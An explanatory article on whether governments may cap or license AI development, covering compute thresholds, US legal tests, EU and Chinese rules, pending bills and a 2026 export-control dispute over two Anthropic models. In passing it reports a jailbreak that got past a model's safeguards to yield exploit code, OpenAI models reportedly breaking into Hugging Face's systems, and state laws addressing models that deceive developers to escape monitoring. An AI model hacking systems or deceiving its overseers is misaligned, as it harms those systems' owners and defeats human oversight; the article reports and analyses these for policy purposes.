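# Whether governments may cap or license the development of AI capability

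## What does it mean to cap or license AI capability?

A capability cap forbids artificial intelligence (AI) systems above a stated level of power. A license is permission that a developer must get from a government before training a model, releasing it or opening it to users. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed both, mostly because they fear that very capable systems could help people build weapons or could escape human control. Opponents argue that such rules would restrict speech, property and the freedom to think with the best tools available. Whether a government may impose a cap or a license requirement depends on what the rule restricts, which stage of a model's development or use it covers, and which jurisdiction's law applies.

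### From training to use

An AI model learns from examples rather than from rules written by hand. It contains a network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. Training adjusts these weights, often billions of them, until the network does its task well. Developers of language models begin with pre-training, in which the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm corrects the weights according to the errors. Meta's Llama Team (2024) explained in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that a pre-trained model has learned a great deal about language but does not yet follow instructions, and that several rounds of further training on human feedback, known as post-training, made theirs behave like an assistant.

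The expensive part of developing an AI model is the computation, or compute. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, estimates that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can therefore build a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time.

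Training produces a set of model weights, a large file of numbers that, together with the architecture (the plan of how the units connect), makes up the working model. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. Many companies therefore keep the file on their own servers and let users send requests through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. The company can then filter requests, watch for abuse, fix a fault for everyone at once, or switch the model off.

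Other companies publish a model's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Researchers and small firms can then use a system they could never afford to train, and they can keep private data on their own machines. Users can also remove the model's safeguards with a little more training. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are published. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which hinders casual misuse, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined people can still find the file elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to weigh choices such as training data before they build the model, because they cannot change those choices after release.

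### Where a government can step in

| Point of intervention | What the government controls | What gets past the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sale, export, ownership or rental of large stocks of AI chips | Chips already in private hands |
| Training run | Whether a developer may start a run above a stated size | Improvements made after training |
| Publication of weights | Whether a developer may offer the file for download | Models on company servers; copies already in circulation |
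| Public access | Whether outsiders may use the model through an app or API | Use inside the company; open-weight copies |
| Publication of research | Whether scientists may publish methods and code | Independent rediscovery |

Rules on chips and training runs can stop a model from being built, while rules on weights and public access govern only who can use it. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own staff may fully comply with the rules on weights and access, so a license for public access limits capability less than it first appears to.

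AI models need chips both to train and to run. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews proposals to enlist the companies that rent out computing power, which could verify who their customers are, keep records and help with enforcement. Training is easier to supervise than everyday use because it involves a few large customers with long jobs. Everyday use consists of many small automated requests, and inspecting them means inspecting what people ask. These companies can't supervise open-weight models that run on private hardware.

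An export control, which requires permission to send technology abroad or disclose it to foreign nationals, can cover chips, weights or technical research. Secrecy rules for domestic research also have a precedent in the US Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment it is created. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a similar scheme for AI. Mark and Scher consider both secrecy and licensing sound policy, and their paper explains how to make such rules survive in court.

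### Caps, licenses and milder rules

The simplest cap would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). It would make no exception for safe models, so a developer could not comply just by being careful.

A license allows an activity on certain conditions. For example, a rule might require a company to get a permit before offering the public a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and grant the permit if the company shows that it guards its weights against theft. This rule doesn't require proof that the model itself is safe. Approval regulation does require the developer to show safety, and to do so before each stage, as drug makers and aircraft builders must. Mark and Scher describe three American precedents. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its production. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug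 from the laboratory through human trials to the market and beyond. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permission to build a reactor and another to run it. Applied to AI, this approach would require approval before training, before the release of weights and before API access. A concrete rule might prohibit large training runs until an agency has accepted the developer's written safety case. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, urged serious consideration of such a regime, but listed groundwork that governments should lay before applying it to frontier models.

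A temporary halt stops everyone at once, either for a fixed time or until some condition holds. For example, a rule might ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP for six months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute as the trigger for such a pause. It cites figures from regulatory proposals, including 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP *per second* for a cluster of chips. The training figure measures total computation and the cluster figure measures speed, so a rule needs to state which measure it uses.

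A duty to disclose does not itself prohibit developing a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and may argue in the same notice that the model is not among the most capable. Disclosure can still lead to stricter measures, since the Commission also has the power to order a model's recall from the market.

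In practice these categories overlap. A license requirement works as a cap if no developer can meet its conditions, and a government that readily grants waivers from a cap is in effect licensing development.

### Two ways to measure capability

A limit on capability needs a yardstick, and the candidates are compute and testing. For a standard language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the estimate of training compute is

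C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the weights and similar learned numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

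6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This model would exceed a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP but not one of 10²⁶. It is similar to Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama Team reported that the training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* relays the estimate that the largest training runs passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025.

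One can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the AI Act, gives the example of a chip that peaks at 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would take about twelve weeks to train the 400-billion-parameter model. Developers can do this calculation fairly easily. *Thomson* (2026), one developer's account of its own models, estimates 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger model, or 7.1 × 10²³ if every chip had run at full speed. Both figures are far below the European threshold.

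However, the estimate's accuracy depends on the rules for counting. Models known as mixtures of experts use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only that fraction counts. *UberWeb* (2026) lists a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/28 of the figure in the worked example. The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30 percent margin of error. It counts the compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer discards, but excludes safety tests and failed experiments. It also excludes the training of the "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns from the output of a stronger one. This is a large omission if the aim is to track capability, because the new model can gain much of the parent's skill with a small fraction of the compute.

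Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, gave the best-known defense of compute as a measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, the calculation costs little, and an outsider such as a cloud company can check it without learning trade secrets. They conceded that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, because some large models are harmless and some small ones are not. They also favored counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent. But by their own account, post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Recent progress has also relied more on post-training and on longer computation when a model is used. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses counting the compute spent on use as well. Regulators would then have to learn what people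 are using their computers for, which is much more intrusive than checking whether a large training run is under way.

Testing measures capability directly. Evaluators give the model standard sets of problems, or have experts probe it for particular dangerous skills. A rule could then forbid the release of any model that gives a novice effective help with a biological weapon. Tests track the harm the government fears more closely, but they are harder to do well. Heim and Koessler point out that small changes in the wording of a request can change the result, and that failure to find a skill does not prove the model lacks it. For open-weight models, evaluators have to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that the gap between models with and without safeguards widens as models grow.

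The two measures also differ in timing. Evaluators can test a model only once it at least partly exists, so a rule meant to prevent a training run has to rely on compute or a forecast. Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter and testing to decide what a developer must then do. Their proposal supports requiring developers who reach a compute threshold to notify regulators or submit to tests. It gives much less support to a flat ban at that threshold, although they would accept precautionary measures there if regulators could lift them once they proved unnecessary.

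### Power, rights and justification

Three questions often run together in this debate, and a rule can pass any one of them and fail another.

One question is whether a particular government body has the power to cap or license AI capability. The US Food and Drug Administration cannot license cars, however dangerous they may be, because Congress has not given it that authority. Congress could give an agency that authority at any time.

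Even when a government has the power to regulate something, a right may limit how it uses that power. Congress can regulate trade between the states, including trade in newspapers, but it may not ban a newspaper for its opinions. The rights that might limit AI regulation include old ones, such as free speech and property, and newer ones, such as a right to compute and cognitive liberty. A right to compute is a claimed or enacted right to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. Cognitive liberty is a claimed right of self-determination over one's own mind and thinking.

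Whether a limit is morally justified is a separate question from whether it is legal. The Eighteenth Amendment put the American ban on alcohol beyond legal doubt, but people kept arguing about whether the ban was just and whether it was wise until its repeal. Conversely, a court may strike down a limit that would have been both just and useful. Justice and wisdom are also separate questions, since a government may be within its moral rights and still choose a rule that does not work.

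### How courts test a limit

American courts first choose a test for judging a law, and that choice often settles the case. The default for economic regulation is rational-basis review, the most lenient test. A law passes if a legislature could reasonably have thought that it served a legitimate purpose. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription, even though it admitted that the requirement might often be wasteful.

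Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to many content-neutral rules that burden speech. A rule is content-neutral if neither its justification nor its terms depend on what anyone expresses. To survive, the rule must serve an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a New York City rule that controlled the volume of concerts in Central Park by requiring bands to use the city's sound system and technician. The city did not have to prove that no less restrictive rule would have worked.

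A rule that singles out certain subjects or views usually faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against Gilbert, Arizona, which had put tighter limits on signs giving directions to a church service than on political signs. But governments sometimes win. That same year the Court let Florida bar judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money and observed, as Mark and Scher stress, that a rule can be narrowly tailored without being perfectly tailored.

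A prior restraint is a government order or permit rule that stops expression before it happens, where ordinary law would punish it afterward. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Lawyers usually quote the standard from Justice Stewart's separate opinion, which requires that publication surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Courts accept permit systems for speech somewhat more readily if they have safeguards, which Mark and Scher list as clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court and a burden of proof on the government. Maryland's film censors, who had to approve every movie before a theater could show it, lost in court in 1965 because their system lacked such safeguards. A content-neutral permit system, such as one for large gatherings in a city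 park, needs fewer of them.

European and international human-rights law relies mainly on proportionality. A limit on a right must have a basis in law, be suitable for a legitimate aim, be necessary for that aim, and not burden the individual too heavily for what it achieves. In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), the police had indefinitely kept the fingerprints and DNA of people suspected but not convicted of crimes. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the records served to prevent crime, but it found a violation because the police kept everyone's data regardless of the seriousness of the alleged offense or the suspect's age.

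## Which limits exist, and which have been proposed?

As of December 2026, no government caps the capability of AI models. Among the leading AI powers, only China legally requires companies to get clearance before offering a model to the public. American states and the European Union mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. The US federal government reviews some models before release under an arrangement it calls voluntary. Members of Congress have proposed a license, several powers to stop dangerous models, and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

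| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | What it can stop | License or cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | A company's signature | The company | Nothing | Neither |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Hacking skill in classified tests | National Security Agency | Nothing, on its own terms | Neither on paper |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Very large training runs | The developer, under threat of fines | Nothing | Neither |
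| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | European Commission | Availability in the EU, after the fact | Neither |
| Chinese filing rules | A generative AI service open to the public | Cyberspace Administration of China | Public launch | License |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Capacity for catastrophic harm | Department of Homeland Security | Operation of the system | Neither |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier models | Commerce Department | Models it finds dangerous | Neither |
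| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Commerce Department | Release, and overly fast growth in capability | Close to a license; allows a cap on pace |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Advanced models | Commerce Department | Release without approval | License |
| California SB 27 (bill) | Over $1 billion a year on frontier research, and a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | The legislature | Research computing above a set share | Cap on pace |
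| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence | Congress, with a new department | Superintelligence itself | Cap |
| Aguirre's compute limits | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | National law and treaty | Training and operation | Cap, with licenses below it |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | Treaty members | Training | Cap, with licenses below it |

### Voluntary federal review

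The weakest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Its commitments are voluntary, so they give officials no power to stop a model. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) names six companies that agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, first met in October. At that meeting it commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

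Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, set up a review of individual models. It directs security agencies to build classified tests of how well AI models attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Only cyber capability triggers the review, so it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

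Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The order itself therefore creates neither a license nor a cap. But the clause applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, out of public access.

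OpenAI then released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive policy group, recounts both events. It argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because companies have seen what may happen to those that decline.

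Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who may read it. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two are not independent. Some of the secrecy looks avoidable. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a level of compute or capability so that developers know whether to expect review. For now, a company that waits for clearance is in much the same position as a license holder, except that it has no public standard to meet.

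### State disclosure laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting fine-tuning and other later training. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it.

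Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Officials do not approve the developer's framework and cannot hold back a model. Developers largely write the standard they must meet, so a company can comply by publishing a lax framework and following it. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on how officials apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices will have consequences well beyond the state.

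New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The stronger version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban.

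Illinois has since enacted SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey of the three laws by the Washington think tank AEI, groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The survey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, but they also include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring.

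CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that frontier AI regulations now share a core requirement that developers publish a safety framework. A few years ago the debate was about stronger measures, and OpenAI itself argued for licensing powerful models.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act also gives officials power over the model itself. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model based on factors such as its test results or number of users. The developer of a model in either group must test it, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft.

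These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Even so, the Act does not require a license. A developer that has notified the Commission may train and release its model without waiting for an answer. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and Meta refused to sign, comes closer to limiting development. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable, though the Commission can later dispute that judgment.

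### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilize people. Officials interpret that description broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs the system through its provincial offices. More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025.

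Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company compiles at least 2,000 test questions and samples the model's answers, at least 90 percent of which must be acceptable. It must also show that the model refuses at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights.

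Officially the process is a "filing", but a company cannot lawfully launch without completing it, so the system is a license for public access. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida that opposes government vetting, describes it as a registration process that turned into licensing and gave Beijing a veto over the products and what they may express. The large number of approvals shows that companies can get the license, but not how many applicants gave up or changed their models to pass.

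Chinese law does not use this license to limit capability. The Measures exempt research and internal use and contain no compute threshold. A company may train the most powerful model in the country without filing, but it needs clearance to offer even a modest chatbot to the public.

### Bills before Congress

A 2025 Senate bill on testing advanced AI already included the idea of a federal license. It would require a plan for permanent oversight that recommends standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results (text on congress.wiki). The 2026 bills would give the government direct powers over models.

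Two proposals appeared on July 23, days after news that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* specifies that the Department of Homeland Security would hold this power over systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". The bill would create an emergency stop rather than a license or a cap, because companies would not need permission to build or release anything.

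The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft drew heavy criticism because it would have overridden state laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a national framework based on risk. The Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group that favors the bill, notes that it included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. The power over development applies earlier than a power over release and could stop a model before anyone uses it.

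Trahan published a revised version in November without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the revision sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more capable successors.

The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act share a basic design, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous models. FRONTIER is the least demanding, because it contains no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to check developers. A developer could release a model without prior approval but would risk an order to stop.

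Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, 2026, would create a full licensing requirement, under which no developer could release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Independent organizations would do the checking. The requirement would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

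The SAFE AI Act would address that gap. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft soon afterward. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before they were deployed, publicly or internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Approval regulation rests on the same reasoning, but the draft stops just short of licensing because it would give the government a veto without requiring developers to hold a permit.

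The same draft would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft sets no number, so it would authorize a cap on pace without setting one. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

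Senators have been negotiating a separate text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

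### Limits on pace and outright caps

California may be the first to test a numerical limit on the pace of frontier AI research. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 8, 2026. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. From April 2027, these developers could devote no more than a set percentage of their compute to frontier research, which includes training runs, experiments and running AI research agents. After each change to a model's weights, they would also have to observe a waiting period before using the model to automate frontier research. During that period, they could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security.

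In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) welcome the bill as a way to slow AI development meaningfully. They are forecasters at the AI Futures Project and have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors. The bill would push companies to use a larger share of their compute to serve customers. One weakness is that it limits research to a percentage of a company's compute, so the company could still increase its research compute by adding chips. Under a 40 percent limit, a company with a million chips could use 400,000 of them for research, or 800,000 if it doubled its fleet.

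The most sweeping bill in Congress would cap AI capability outright. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it at the start of September 2026 (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). The text, which they unveiled later that month, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban depends on what a system can do, which regulators cannot test before the system exists.

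Caps on compute avoid that problem by naming a number. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed two in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). No one could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and no one could run an AI system at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The second figure corresponds to about 100,000 of the chips in the European Commission's example, all working at peak speed. A cluster at that limit would take about 116 days to reach the first figure:

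10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP per second = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days.

The largest training runs had already passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so Aguirre's cap left developers room for less than a tenfold increase in scale. Countries could raise the cap by international agreement. He also proposed tiers of regulation for systems below the cap. The strictest tier would be a form of licensing, requiring official approval for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

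The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, proposed a limit a thousand times lower. Its draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and all post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would in effect need a license. Developers would have to report them in advance to a technical body, which could monitor them and refuse permission if it did not get enough access.

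Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, used 38 times the compute that the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but new training would have to stay far below the scale of recent years. To enforce this, the treaty would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility open to monitoring. The threshold is low because even a small cluster can do a large amount of computation given enough time. At half their peak speed, 16 of these chips would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

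The treaty would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, since better algorithms could let developers build a dangerous model with less compute than the cap allows. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

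## Can the US executive restrict a model without a new law?

The executive branch has already restricted models without a new law once, in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. The dispute ended before any court ruled on whether the department had that power. Existing law gives officials a fair claim to control who receives a model's weights, but a much weaker one to control who may ask the model questions. A general licensing system would probably need an act of Congress.

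### The Fable and Mythos order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had extra safeguards, including filters that passed risky questions about cybersecurity or biology to an older model. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations for defending computer systems.

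On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered people abroad, people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. News Times (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

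The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's side from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

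Anthropic described something much smaller. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities when the company tested them on the same material. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

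These tests come from the company with the most to gain, but they are specific enough for others to check. The government has not published its own evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that the order rested on an official risk assessment and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. Even if Anthropic is right about the demonstration, officials could have had reason to worry, because Fable ran on the same model as Mythos and relied on safeguards to keep the strongest hacking skills from the public.

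The first legal challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, and they could not do their jobs without Fable.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organizations and for its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The same day, OpenAI announced that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI was responding to a request, and no one has reported a formal order, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

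The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable on July 1, nineteen days after the letter. By then the company had added a filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

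Legion then dropped its suit. Its law firm discussed the dismissal on July 31 in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legion might have been able to continue the suit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man pursue his case after officials took him off the No Fly List, because they had not shown that they would not put him back on.

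### Was access to the models an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require licenses for exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through regulations that allow it to send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice, effective immediately, that the company needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The bureau has often used such letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

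The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One is a regulation that covers items at risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. It's hard to see how that regulation justifies cutting off a Canadian programmer at a legal software company. The other is a section of the act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter whether his department had skipped the interagency review and public notice that go with this section (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

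Both provisions also require an export, such as sending an item out of the country. Another kind is a "deemed export", which happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. The law treats that as an export to the foreign national's home country. Under the regulations, a release happens, roughly, when the foreign national inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in speech or writing.

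Model weights fit these definitions best. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers them the actual technology. But Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would not have affected ordinary users. It would have affected foreign employees who work with the weights, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to fix the flaw.

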